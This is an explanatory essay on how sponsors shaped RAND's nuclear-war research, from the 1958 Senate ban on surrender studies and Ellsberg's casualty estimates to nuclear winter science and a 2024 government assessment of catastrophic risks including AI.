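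They therefore advised the government to plan mainly for small attacks of this kind, which they called the easiest and cheapest to prepare for, the least unlikely, and the most neglected. They recommended preparations the government could speed up in a crisis, resources set aside for recovery, more protection where people lived close together, and possibly civil defense agreements with the Soviet Union. They thought too much attention to a massive surprise attack had hampered realistic planning, though they did not want planners to ignore the possibility.

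This advice suited an agency that had to justify shelters, because shelters help most when the attack is small and the warning is long. The authors also had independent reasons for it, namely the new missiles and their view that the Soviets were cautious. A planner with little money may sensibly prepare for the war that is more likely and easier to survive. But the worst case then gets less study, and in 1965 the authors claimed only "low-to-medium confidence" in some of the conditions they expected to make a future war less destructive.

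## When did the Air Force or Congress push back?

In August 1958, the same year RAND issued its report on civil defense, the US Senate voted to stop the government from paying for any study of an American surrender. Many people in Washington thought RAND had written one. The book they had in mind, *Strategic Surrender* by Paul Kecskemeti of RAND's social science division, was mostly a history of the Second World War.

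### A book about four surrenders

Kecskemeti began the work with public money while Truman was president. He worked on it part-time, so he did not finish until 1958, according to American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004), a history of the Senate debate. About 184 of the book's 258 pages cover the surrenders of France, Italy, Germany and Japan.

Kecskemeti defined surrender as an agreement between winner and loser to skip the last round of fighting. Both sides avoid losses, so even a beaten government has something to bargain with. For example, after Hitler's death the last German government kept fighting in the east while its forces readily surrendered to the British and Americans, and between 2.5 and 3 million Germans escaped the Russians during that time. Kecskemeti criticized the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender, partly because a winner who refuses to deal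 with the enemy's government may find nobody left with the authority to surrender.

Only thirteen pages of Kecskemeti's book *Strategic Surrender* looked ahead, according to a review of the same title (Amrine, 1958). Kecskemeti thought a country might one day be able to destroy all of an enemy's important forces in a first strike, and could then obtain a surrender without fighting. He did not name either country. He also thought a full nuclear attack would leave the loser with too little organized society to hand over, and so with nothing to bargain with. He concluded that Americans would have to expect less from war than total victory.

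### What the newspaper reported

On 8 August 1958 Thomas Phillips, a retired Army general who wrote on military affairs for the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, reported that three nonprofit agencies were studying for the Defense Department whether the country could survive an all-out nuclear attack and go on fighting. One of them, he wrote, was studying when it would be better to surrender than to continue a lost war.

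Readers in Congress and elsewhere connected this with the title of Kecskemeti's book. RAND replied that the book never discussed a hypothetical American surrender. The editors of the Air Force Association's magazine, which published Amrine's review, told readers that the report Phillips had implied did not exist.

The editors later took this back. In *More About Strategic Surrender*, a letter to the magazine, Phillips explained that Kecskemeti's book was one of the three studies, but that the one about when to surrender belonged to another agency. He had not named the agency because its director had mentioned the work in an interview about something else. The third study, sponsored by the Army, was about civil defense and estimated that between 15 million and 90 million Americans could die.

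Phillips was defending his own reporting, but the editors who had contradicted him now agreed that the study existed. The Associated Press had also quoted a senator who said a Pentagon research official told him that part of a broad study of all-out war covered the conditions that might force either country to surrender. American Diplomacy nevertheless concludes that there was no government-sponsored surrender study. Both accounts could be right if somebody had considered when a losing country might have to surrender but nobody had written a plan for doing so.

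The scandal over studying surrender began partly with a high-ranking Air Force general's worry about the bomber force. The general had drawn Phillips's attention to the studies. He argued that if a Soviet surprise attack destroyed three-quarters of SAC, the United States would from then on lose ten cities for every Soviet city it destroyed. Phillips wanted to show that American forces were inadequate, and he used surrender as a warning of where that could lead.

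### The Senate's ban

Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force, used Phillips's article to attack President Eisenhower's defense policy. Richard Russell, a Democrat from Georgia, was more upset by the idea of the study, and he proposed amending a spending bill to forbid such work.

The administration tried to calm the controversy. The Defense Department said the main purpose of Kecskemeti's book was to understand what might make America's enemies surrender. Eisenhower's press secretary said the government had spent no public money on studying an American surrender and never would. Russell did not mind officials studying past surrenders, even as far back as Attila the Hun, but he thought Americans needed to know that their government would not consider an American surrender even as a theoretical exercise.

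Several senators disliked the amendment but felt trapped, because opposing it would make them seem willing to surrender and supporting it would seem to confirm that the government had been studying how to surrender. Styles Bridges of New Hampshire wanted to dismiss any official who took part in such a study and compared the work to Communist brainwashing. John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky objected that the amendment showed a lack of faith in the government. Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader and a friend of Russell's, pleaded with him overnight without success. According to American Diplomacy, the Senate then passed the amendment 88 to 2.

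The ban became law on 27 August in the U.S. Congress's *Supplemental Appropriation Act, 1959* (1958). The ban forbids the use of government funds to pay anyone "to conduct a study or to plan when and how or in what circumstances" the United States should surrender "this country and its people to any foreign power". It also forbids paying the salary of any official who proposes or contracts for such work. Russell had worded the ban to cover money from "this or any other act", so it did not expire with that year's budget. It was still in the federal code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Study or Plan of Surrender; Use of Appropriations*.

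### What the ban changed

American Diplomacy treats the law as having had no consequences. The law did not affect Kecskemeti's book, which was already finished, and researchers could still study past surrenders or the survival of a nuclear war. It covers only money appropriated by Congress, so RAND might have been able to pay for a surrender study from its own funds, though doing so after that vote would have been a serious political risk.

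Phillips pointed out that nobody could seriously estimate 90 million American deaths without asking whether to stop fighting earlier, while the country still had something to bargain with. Under a law passed in August 1958, an official who commissioned a study of that question could lose his salary. The law's effect on research is hard to measure because an official who decides not to propose a study usually leaves no record of the decision.

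The replies to Russell also show that few people wanted to defend asking the question. RAND spoke only for its own book, the White House said only that no public money had paid for such a study, and the Secretary of Defense called the studies theoretical, but none of them argued that the question was worth studying. Amrine acknowledged that cool-headed people might want military planners to consider the possibility, but he refused to discuss it, partly because he saw no use in "further stirring up the animals".

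### A delayed report and a week in Paris

The Air Force usually objected more quietly. In the late 1950s Fritz Sallagar led a RAND study of limited nuclear war, in which the two sides would use some nuclear weapons but stop short of an all-out exchange. His team wrote a political and military scenario, set in Iran, to show how such a war could plausibly happen. Most planners at the time were thinking only about intercontinental war, and the Air Staff delayed releasing the results.

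Jack Ellis, who worked on the study, tells this story in RAND's anniversary volume, but he does not say how long the delay lasted. RAND's results went to the Air Force first, so the Air Staff could hold them back without forbidding the research. The Air Staff eventually distributed the reports, and Ellis believes they helped persuade planners that they had to prepare for limited nuclear war.

Ellis also recalls a team that questioned NATO's "tripwire" strategy for defending Western Europe, which relied on a fairly small force whose main purpose was to trigger nuclear retaliation. The findings made the team unpopular with senior officials. Its members waited in Paris for a week before NATO's supreme commander in Europe reluctantly let them present their results. Both of these stories end well, but they come from an anniversary volume, where stories often do.

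### Was the 1959 freeze a punishment?

The Air Force also froze RAND's budget in 1959. Prasad and Schneider suspect that the Air Force was both short of money and annoyed by RAND's findings.

The Air Force had more reason to worry about RAND's advice on new weapons than about the basing study, in which Wohlstetter's team had told it to move its bombers, not to give them up. By 1959 the Navy was developing Polaris, a missile launched from submerged submarines that an enemy would have trouble finding. The Air Force wanted to build the B-70, a very fast high-altitude bomber, although long-range missiles could soon do much of the same work. An analyst who cared most about surviving a first strike might well have preferred Polaris to the B-70, and that conclusion would have threatened the Air Force's funding and mission.

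Disputes over these weapons would have given the Air Force a motive to punish RAND, but the freeze looks more like ordinary cost-cutting, because the Air Force kept paying RAND the same amount while its own budget was shrinking. Annoyance may have played a smaller part by making officers less willing to treat RAND as an exception.

The freeze also gave RAND more reason to seek work from customers other than the Air Force, who already provided about a third of its outside funding. The Air Force soon tried to get some control over that work too.

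### Zuckert's rules

By 1961 some members of Congress were asking why the Air Force used so many outside advisers, and companies were complaining that the government was moving into their business. Eugene Zuckert, Kennedy's Secretary of the Air Force, defended the nonprofit centers but issued a stricter policy for five of them, including RAND.

Zuckert wrote that he wanted the centers to have "freedom of thought and independence on technical matters", and his rules were mostly about business. According to the text in Air & Space Forces Magazine, a center would have to coordinate with the Air Force before taking work from another agency or a company. It would also have to open its business affairs to inspection "much as an actual Air Force operation", and the Air Force would review whether its salaries were reasonable. Zuckert also wanted the centers' boards to consider letting the Secretary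 decide what happened to their assets if they closed.

A center could still use its contract fee for independent research, which Zuckert said he wanted to encourage, but only if it planned the work carefully and kept it "within reasonable bounds". The policy would have given the Air Force more say over RAND's fee-funded research and its work for other clients, though it did not dictate RAND's conclusions. Fees paid for most of RAND's private research, and other clients gave it some protection against an Air Force budget freeze.

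Some of the five centers thought the policy was too severe, and others too negative. One Air Force official replied that the centers were not traditional contractors and that their special relationship with the service could not be ignored.

### "With a gun at our head"

In 1962, Zuckert was still under heavy pressure from Congress to cut back on consultants, and he tried to restrict RAND. Max Golden, the Air Force's general counsel, met Frank Collbohm, RAND's president, to look for a compromise. Hounshell does not list the terms in dispute, but they probably resembled the policy of a few months earlier.

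Golden described the meeting in a memorandum to Zuckert on 28 April. By his account, Collbohm said that the Air Force could either give RAND what it wanted or close it down immediately. After listening for more than an hour, Golden told Collbohm that he was overwhelmed by the dedication of RAND's staff, but that the Air Force, unlike RAND, could not allow itself "the callous luxury of jeopardizing the national interest". So he accepted the old terms, as he put it, "with a gun at our head".

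The memorandum gives only Golden's side. He was explaining to his boss why he had given in, so he had reason to make Collbohm sound unreasonable, but he is very unlikely to have made up the concession itself.

Hounshell attributes the outcome to the Air Force's growing dependence on RAND. Zuckert had also just argued publicly that nonprofit centers made a unique contribution, so letting the best known of them close would have been awkward. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had hired several RAND analysts, including the economist Charles Hitch as his comptroller, so it would probably have been hard to explain to him why RAND had to shut down.

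Collbohm may have been bluffing, but officials who remembered him turning down a large opportunity had some reason to take his threat seriously. In the 1950s, senior officials and Air Force officers had asked whether RAND would take charge of engineering the first intercontinental missiles. He refused at once because he thought the job would change RAND unacceptably. Bruno Augenstein, RAND's missile specialist, recalled that some colleagues thought Collbohm was exaggerating.

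### The Air Force goes elsewhere

RAND won the argument but gradually lost much of the Air Force's goodwill. McNamara's office paid for a growing share of RAND's research, which often conflicted with what the Air Force wanted. McNamara also introduced budgeting methods that RAND's economists had developed for the Air Force, which had rejected them. Officers had to defend their proposals against former RAND analysts who used RAND's methods.

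According to Hounshell, this alienated the Air Force, which eventually developed much of its systems analysis largely independently of RAND. In 1966 RAND decided to expand into research on domestic social policy. The Air Force kept its contract with RAND but no longer needed its advice as much. This reduced need was harder for RAND to resist than Zuckert's demands, because Collbohm had no proposal to reject. If Golden had been negotiating after the Air Force had built up its own analysis, he might not have felt coerced.

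### Restraint inside RAND

Builder wrote that the Air Force was not "the only leash" on radical ideas, and that RAND's own specialists were often the first to attack them. A new idea could make the knowledge they earned their living from less valuable. RAND's managers were proud of its reputation for innovation but worried about challenging clients, and some of those worries were justified. Builder credited RAND's reputation more to individuals who fought for their ideas than to its research environment.

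In July 1958, Kahn issued an internal RAND paper called "Why Shelters?", in which he argued for protecting the Air Force's missile silos and bomber hangars against attack. He implied in his preface that Larry Henderson, one of RAND's research managers, was unhappy about distributing it outside the Air Force, and that another colleague thought the paper was, on the whole, "undesirable". People at RAND were uneasy about the paper even though its advice might have helped the Air Force, their sponsor.

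Security clearances could also make researchers careful. The mathematician Richard Bellman had severe trouble keeping his in the 1950s, and some of his colleagues shunned him. Hounshell could not tell from Bellman's memoir whether they thought he was a Communist or disliked him for giving the FBI the names of Communists he had known. Bellman got through it and stayed at RAND for thirteen years, but anyone who saw this had a reason to avoid attracting attention.

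Researchers sometimes softened their ideas in advance. In the 1970s a few proposed aircraft without pilots on board, which they knew Air Force pilots would dislike. They called the aircraft "remotely piloted vehicles" to make clear that pilots would still control them from the ground, but the name won over hardly anyone. In the 1960s others had proposed large floating bases, made of joined barges, for wars in places where the United States had no bases on land. None of the services liked the idea enough to support a thorough evaluation. RAND could not develop it much further without a sponsor, even though nobody had banned it or kept it secret.

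The Air Force therefore had little need to forbid questions. In these disputes, only Congress banned a question outright. The Air Force had more control over publication, because it received RAND's reports first and most work on nuclear war was secret. Its attempts to control RAND through funding were less successful while it depended on RAND's research. But RAND's own staff could discourage a question before anyone outside heard of it, and their caution is the hardest of these limits to trace.

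## What did RAND's nuclear research miss, and was the sponsor the reason?

Few RAND analysts are likely to have seen the US plan for fighting a nuclear war. The military's estimates of deaths left out fire, which might have killed more people than anything else. The scientists who showed in the early 1980s that smoke from burning cities might cool the whole planet mostly worked outside RAND. Air Force sponsorship explains only part of these gaps. Military secrecy, long-standing methods of calculation and the limits of the science at the time explain much of the rest.

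### The plan that civilians did not see

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, joined RAND's staff in June 1959 and specialized in how commanders would control nuclear weapons. His memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) describes how closely the military guarded its nuclear war plan. According to a New York Review of Books review, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered that not even the Secretary of Defense should see the plan or learn the name of the document that contained it. Kennedy's officials had never heard of it when they took office in 1961.

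If the Secretary of Defense could not see the plan, most people at RAND very probably could not either. *Nuclear War Planning & Study of Crises*, a page on Ellsberg's website, calls his knowledge of it "almost unique for a civilian". Brent Bradley, however, wrote in RAND's anniversary volume that the Air Force had allowed RAND wide access to its operations, technology, intelligence and plans. Both accounts can be true, because an air force has many kinds of plans. Wohlstetter's team knew where the Air Force meant to put its bombers, but they could not tell from that which cities the bombers would attack or how many people would die.

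Ellsberg began to learn about the war plan while on loan from RAND to an Office of Naval Research study in the Pacific. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces there, let the study team talk to anyone and see anything that concerned the control of nuclear weapons. So Ellsberg's access came through the Navy, although the Air Force was paying for most of RAND's work.

The same study found a danger of accidental war that Fred Iklé's case of a lone airman did not cover. Eisenhower had secretly authorized regional commanders to launch nuclear weapons in a crisis if they lost contact with Washington or he was incapacitated. Felt had passed this authority down to some of his own subordinates. Communications between Washington and Hawaii failed once a day on average, as did those between Hawaii and the western Pacific.

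### 600 million dead

By the spring of 1961 Ellsberg was working mainly for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, though RAND still paid him. He drafted a question asking the Joint Chiefs how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if they carried out their plans for general nuclear war. Officers he knew on the Air Force's planning staff were convinced nobody had ever worked this out. Ellsberg hoped the Chiefs would have to admit this, which would help the Secretary of Defense change the plans. Robert Komer, a White House official, sent the question in Kennedy's name and showed Ellsberg the answer about a week later.

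The Chiefs did have an estimate. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) recalled a graph that started at 275 million deaths within hours of the attack and rose to 325 million after six months, as people died of injuries and fallout. He then drafted another question about the rest of the world, which the Chiefs also answered promptly.

| Region | Deaths expected from American attacks |
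|---|---|
| Soviet Union and China | 325 million after six months |
| Eastern Europe | About 100 million |
| Western Europe | Up to 100 million, depending on the wind |
| Mostly neutral countries near the Soviet bloc or China | At least 100 million |

Ellsberg put the death toll from an American nuclear attack at roughly 600 million, about a fifth of the people then alive. The figure excluded the injured and anyone killed by Soviet retaliation. Fallout from American attacks on the submarine pens at Leningrad would have wiped out Finland.

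These figures rest on Ellsberg's memory of papers meant only for the president. He gives the same total at the start of his book, and *The Secret Daniel Ellsberg Really Worries About*, Hertsgaard's interview with him, quotes it. The New York Review instead reports about 380 million dead in Russia and China over six months, all from radiation. The accounts agree that the military expected to kill hundreds of millions of people and had recorded the number in writing.

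The plan was also rigid. The Air Force and Navy would have attacked the same list of targets, including 151 cities, whether the United States struck first or retaliated. They would have held nothing in reserve and would have attacked China even if it had no part in the war. Ellsberg says Eisenhower insisted on a single plan largely to save money.

RAND's analysts did not need the secret plan to estimate roughly how many people an attack on every large Soviet city would kill. But their 1956 report on protecting the bombers measured retaliation by the share of urban targets destroyed, not by deaths, and Kahn's table listed only American deaths. Soviet deaths were missing as much because of what RAND chose to measure as because it lacked access to the plan.

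The New York Review attributes the secrecy to rivalry between the services, the technical difficulty of coordinating the attack, and General LeMay's wish to be free from meddling. LeMay led the Strategic Air Command and then rose higher in the Air Force, so part of the sponsor had an interest in keeping analysts away from the plan. But the Chiefs kept the same secret from the Secretary of Defense, and an institute funded by foundations would probably have learned even less.

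Secrecy also distorted RAND's picture of the enemy. In September 1961 Ellsberg learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles ready to fire. They stood unprotected at a single test site, and their liquid fuel made them slow to launch. A national intelligence estimate that June had put the number at fifty, and some Air Force officers had argued for a hundred. RAND's 1956 report, which relied partly on Air Force intelligence, had tested the bombers against an attack by 250 missiles in 1961. Only people cleared to see spy-plane and satellite photographs could know how far off the estimates were.

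Once a few civilians saw the plan, they began to change it. Ellsberg drafted new guidance from the Secretary of Defense to the Joint Chiefs in 1961 and later said he had got China off the list of automatic targets.

### Why the estimates left out fire

The Chiefs' estimate was probably much too low, because it covered blast and fallout but not fire. Ellsberg takes this point from the Stanford scholar Lynn Eden, whose book *Whole World on Fire* (2004) is about how military planners calculated the damage from nuclear weapons. The heat from a hydrogen bomb can set fire to buildings many kilometers away. These fires may then merge into a firestorm, in which rising hot air draws in wind from all sides.

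For most strategic weapons, Ellsberg writes, a firestorm would do damage two to five times as far out as the blast. Area grows with the square of the radius, so the firestorm would cover 4 to 25 times as much ground. Deaths would not rise in the same proportion, because fewer people live at the edges of a city and fallout would have killed some of them anyway. Ellsberg's rough estimate was that a realistic count would be about double the Chiefs' figure, or a billion people or more, which suggests how much leaving out fire may have mattered.

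Ellsberg calls the omission of fire deliberate and says the planners justified it on the grounds that fire is harder to predict than blast or fallout. Eden puts more weight on organizational habit. The Air Force came out of the Second World War with methods for calculating blast damage to particular kinds of buildings, and its planners kept refining them for nuclear weapons. Nobody put comparable effort into fire. Because the planners had good numbers for blast and none for fire, fire looked impossible to calculate, though part of the reason they had no numbers was that few people had tried to produce them.

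The planners were right that fire is hard to predict. The National Academies' review *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) lists many reasons. A blast wave can blow out flames, but it can also leave smoldering rubble that starts a larger fire. Rubble burns differently from standing buildings, in ways that researchers do not understand well. Modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in the 1940s, and humidity, terrain and firefighting affect how far a fire spreads.

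Whether this excuses the planners depends on what they wanted to know. A commander who must be sure of destroying an airfield is being cautious when he ignores an effect that may not happen. But leaving fire out of an estimate of deaths is a mistake, because it amounts to assuming that fire kills nobody. The planners could have given a wide range instead.

The Air Force also had a possible motive for leaving out fire damage. If planners count only blast, targets look harder to destroy, and the Air Force appears to need more weapons. But habit can explain the omission without any such intent. Eden's argument is about military planners, and RAND's physicists may have thought about fire differently. Still, RAND's analysts were poorly placed to correct official estimates that they could not see.

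### How smoke could cool the planet

Planners who left out fire would also miss the effects of its smoke. City fires produce soot, much of it black carbon, which absorbs sunlight. Rain and settling remove most soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that a firestorm carries into the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. Sunlight heats the soot and the air around it, which can lift the soot higher.

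Less sunlight then reaches the ground. Land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly. Researchers call the severe form of this cooling nuclear winter. Rainfall changes within about two weeks. Smoke and nitrogen oxides also damage the ozone layer, so more ultraviolet light gets through. Harvests could fail in countries that took no part in the war.

Each additional ton of soot blocks less sunlight than the one before. In a simple model, the share of sunlight that passes through a layer of soot is e^(−τ), where τ, the optical depth, is proportional to the amount of soot. If one war produced enough soot to block half the sunlight, a war that produced twice as much would block three quarters, and one that produced four times as much would block fifteen sixteenths. A war with far fewer weapons could therefore do a large part of the damage of a bigger one, if it burned enough cities. *Nuclear winter*,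 a RAND paper on American and Soviet strategy, raises the possibility that the results of a 100-megaton war might be nearly as severe as those of a 5,000-megaton one.

### An old question and a late answer

Scientists had long been able to imagine a war that threatened the whole species. In 1947 the physicist Edward Teller, who later helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, wrote that an atomic war with greatly improved weapons might "endanger the survival of man". *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), by the astronomer Carl Sagan, opens with these words. By 1982 Teller was more confident, and told Ellsberg that hydrogen bombs could not possibly kill more than a quarter of the world's people. Ellsberg recounts the conversation in his book, in an extract published on the website of WTTW, a Chicago television station.

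Research centers had also studied the climate. The Hudson Institute's series *Special Aspects of Environment Resulting from Various Kinds of Nuclear Wars* (Ayres) included a January 1964 annex on how a thermonuclear war would affect the weather and climate. Two years later, the RAND memorandum *The effects of nuclear war on the weather and climate* (Batten, 1966) covered the same subject. Its number, RM-4989-TAB, lacks the Project RAND suffix, so a client other than the Air Force probably paid for it. RAND's researchers were evidently free to study the climate, though perhaps not with the Air Force's money.

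The idea of nuclear winter came from later work. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published "The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon", which drew attention to the smoke from fires. The next year Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, published a fuller study in *Science* and gave nuclear winter its name. According to Ross's history of the debate, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), the early predictions were twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer.

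In the 1960s, RAND's researchers knew that cities burn and that smoke blocks light, but they lacked atmospheric models good enough to work out how far the smoke would spread and how long it would last. Even *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, a chapter in an earlier National Academies study, described the processes as too complex to predict in detail. The best models available at the time could not show anything smaller than a few hundred kilometers across.

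A rough warning would have needed much less. With a guess at the amount of smoke and the formula for how much sunlight smoke blocks, a researcher could have seen that the question deserved funding. But most people who studied the long-range effects of nuclear war were thinking about fallout. Half of the civil defense agency's library of research on recovery, for example, was about radiation and protection from it. The science of the day explains why nobody had a firm answer before the 1980s better than it explains why so few people looked at smoke.

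### Who found it, and who paid?

Ross argues that scientists' conclusions about nuclear winter have generally followed their employers' interests. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found that a nuclear war could cause severe cooling. Their critics have mostly come from the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, such as Livermore and Los Alamos. Those laboratories had something to lose from Sagan's argument that smoke from burning Soviet cities could threaten the United States even if the Soviet Union never fired back. If he was right, even a successful first strike might be a disaster for the attacker. Teller, who was at Livermore, said there were too many uncertainties to know whether the climate would cool, and called Sagan a "propagandizer".

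Turco does not fit this pattern well. In *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (Turco 1986), he gives his employer as R&D Associates, a firm in Marina del Rey, California. According to a recollection in Digby's collection, much of RAND's Physics Department split off in 1970 to form "RDA", probably the same firm. If so, Turco, who is named first on the TTAPS study, worked for an offshoot of RAND. A company of former RAND physicists presumably depended largely on defense contracts. The Pentagon did not necessarily pay for the TTAPS research, but working for a firm with military clients evidently did not stop Turco from publishing it.

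The military took up the question of nuclear war's effects on climate after others had raised it. *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict* (Muench, Banta et al., 1988) lists Kirtland Air Force Base as a funding source and February 1984 as the starting date, only months after the TTAPS study came out. In March 1985 the Secretary of Defense sent Congress a report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), which covered the scientific uncertainties, a research program across several agencies, and the implications for deterrence and arms reductions.

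RAND's staff were also discussing nuclear winter. Gertler (1985), in *Some policy implications of nuclear winter*, argued that the prospect of it would radically affect targeting and the theory of deterrence. He reasoned that no nuclear weapon could be considered "tactical" any more, because even one meant for a single battlefield might help cool the planet. He suggested that the United States might have to rely more on advanced conventional weapons. This was one of RAND's personal papers, so it is not good evidence that a sponsor wanted the question answered. These reports suggest that defense agencies did not suppress the subject, but started serious work on it only after scientists had made it impossible to ignore.

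### Where the evidence stands

Ross writes that large studies in the 1980s moderated the most extreme predictions but supported the basic finding that a major war would cause catastrophic cooling. Interest fell when the Cold War ended and revived in 2007, when atmospheric scientists modeled a smaller war between India and Pakistan. They predicted harmful cooling, though not a full nuclear winter. They also predicted that a war between the United States and Russia, even with their smaller modern arsenals, would cause cooling at least as great as in the coldest part of the last Ice Age. Scientists at the weapons laboratories have since questioned again how severe the effects would be.

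Congress asked for an independent review in 2021. The National Academies carried it out under a contract with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories. The committee reviewed other people's research, did no modeling of its own, and published its report in June 2025.

The committee did not settle the argument. According to Ross, the research it reviewed largely agrees that the world would cool substantially if large amounts of soot reached the upper atmosphere. The studies disagree about whether that much soot would get there, which depends on what burns, how hot it burns and how high the smoke rises. Even after forty years of climate research, the committee named fire and its emissions, which the war planners had left out, among the least certain steps in the chain.

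Many older studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of large warheads, more than the world now has. The committee proposed that future modelers start from four cases: 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. It also thought a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the Academies' message was to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. This is sensible if the old cases can no longer happen, but the worst war that still could happen may get less attention, as with the Hudson Institute's 1965 advice on civil defense.

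The committee's instructions also left out fallout, so the new review covered only fire. The Joint Chiefs' 1961 count had included fallout but not fire, so neither gives a full account of how many people a nuclear war would kill.

Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories play down the danger because they benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy. His evidence is suggestive, since the division between institutions has lasted for decades. But people who think nuclear weapons make the country safer are also more likely to join a weapons laboratory, which could explain the division. Ross accepts that neither side was politically neutral and that many of the uncertainties are real. His specific complaint is that the laboratories have far more resources than the universities and do not work with them. A United Nations panel expects to publish another study in 2027. The United States abstained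 in the vote to set up the panel, and China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote in favor.

### Arms control and the Air Force's own mission

A study of smoke might embarrass the Air Force, but a convincing plan to eliminate nuclear weapons would have threatened its main job. RAND did a good deal of work on limiting weapons. Robert Levine, an economist who joined RAND in 1957, recalls in the anniversary volume that people seldom used the term "arms control" before the mid-1950s, and that RAND helped define it. Arms control meant controlling weapons to prevent or limit war, which could involve total disarmament but in some circumstances could also mean having more weapons. For instance, a country might add well-protected missiles so that its enemy had less to gain from striking first.

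RAND's researchers treated arms control as a way to strengthen deterrence. Levine is proud that this idea took the subject out of the "never-never land" of proposals for large-scale disarmament. The researchers studied how to check that the other side was keeping an agreement, used games to explore negotiations, and later helped American negotiators with treaties on nuclear tests, missile defenses and long-range weapons. In the early 1970s two of them advised the Air Force on what the talks about long-range weapons would mean for it. In 1990, RAND's study of limits on air power in Europe shaped first the Air Force's position and then the government's.

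All of this was compatible with keeping a large bomber force. None of Levine's examples is a plan to abolish nuclear weapons or to end the Air Force's part in deterrence. The sponsor may have contributed to this, but RAND's researchers also sincerely believed in deterrence. They developed much of their thinking on arms control with professors at Harvard and MIT, whose jobs did not depend on the Air Force and who reached much the same view. Even Ellsberg, when he read the Joint Chiefs' estimate in 1961, accepted the logic of deterrence and was working to make American forces better able to retaliate.

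Money did limit the choice of subject in at least one case. In 1960 Ed Barlow, who had led RAND's big study of air defense, told Frank Collbohm that he was tired of Air Force problems and wanted to work on something else, perhaps more constructive. As Barlow recalled in Digby's collection, Collbohm said that he could, but that there would be no money to pay him. Barlow left RAND soon afterward. RAND had found its own money for the civil defense study only two years earlier, so the lack of money was partly Collbohm's choice. He believed that RAND should have one client and that the client should be able to trust it completely. Barlow also remembered that Collbohm never pressed anyone for a particular result and let people continue with studies he disagreed with.

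## What have government-sponsored centers said about AI catastrophe, and who paid?

The US government has paid RAND to assess the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the researchers reported that they could not tell how likely one was. RAND has since published several studies of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Where these studies explain their funding, RAND started the work itself and paid for it with its own income or donations.

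### The assessment that Congress required

In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events grave enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization". An existential risk is the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction, according to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024).

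*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned it from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, the federally funded research and development center that RAND runs for the department. The department published it around the last week of October 2024.

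In 1958 RAND used its own money to study how civilians might survive a nuclear war. This time the law required a study of human extinction, so RAND did not have to persuade a sponsor that the subject mattered. But the arrangement was narrower than the Air Force's old contract for research on air warfare. RAND and the department must agree on each of the center's tasks, and the department's Science and Technology Directorate paid for the assessment as one of these tasks.

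The researchers could estimate some of the risks from the physical record. They put the yearly chance of the largest kind of volcanic eruption at 6.7 in 100,000, or about one every 15,000 years, which comes to about 0.2 percent over the Act's 30 years. For nuclear war they had only other people's estimates for the 21st century, which ranged from negligible to more than 80 percent.

They gave no figure for AI and called the likelihood of a catastrophe "deeply uncertain", because it depends on human decisions about how to build and use AI, among many other factors. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modeling. They thought AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous. They also thought it could destabilize governments, economies and infrastructure, and might lead to "human disempowerment". They considered unaligned AGI, meaning AGI that does not pursue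 human goals, separately from AI's effects on existing dangers.

Willis and colleagues also listed ways to reduce each risk. For nuclear war, these included bomb shelters, evacuation, food stockpiles and plans to keep the government running. For recovery from an AI catastrophe, they entered "not applicable" in their table, explaining that the possible causes and outcomes are too uncertain.

This is reasonable for a catastrophe in which people lose control of their future, since they might be unable to organize a recovery. It is less convincing for other catastrophes. If AI helped someone start a pandemic, survivors would need roughly what survivors of any other pandemic need. RAND's economists in the 1960s also had no nuclear war to learn from, but they still studied how survivors would be fed.

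### What the department would have disliked

Willis and colleagues recommended more federally funded research, better risk assessments, more international cooperation, and planning methods for handling unresolvable uncertainties. They also advised governments to develop plans and strategies when "adequate evidence" supported the assessments. Since the evidence on AI was among the weakest, an official could use this advice to justify waiting. The advice about unresolvable uncertainties is a reason not to wait, but it is less specific about what to do.

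None of this would have been hard for the Department of Homeland Security to accept. More research would cost money, but some of that money would probably go to the department's own programs and to RAND. The researchers listed pausing AI development "until safety protocols are established" as an option for reducing the risk, but did not include it in their recommendations.

The assessment is a weak test of whether a sponsor will tolerate bad news, because the department's job is to protect the country from disasters and a report that the risk is growing supports its work. The Air Force was in a different position in the 1950s, when RAND told it that its bombers might not survive. A closer comparison would be a study for a military service that planned to rely on advanced AI and might have to give it up.

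### A ten-year forecast without AGI

In 2024 the same center published another study, by Daniel Gerstein and Erin Leidy, on AI and critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. They divided AI into narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, and concluded that by the end of the ten-year period they considered, the technology would "very likely still only have achieved" narrow AI, according to NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* (2024).

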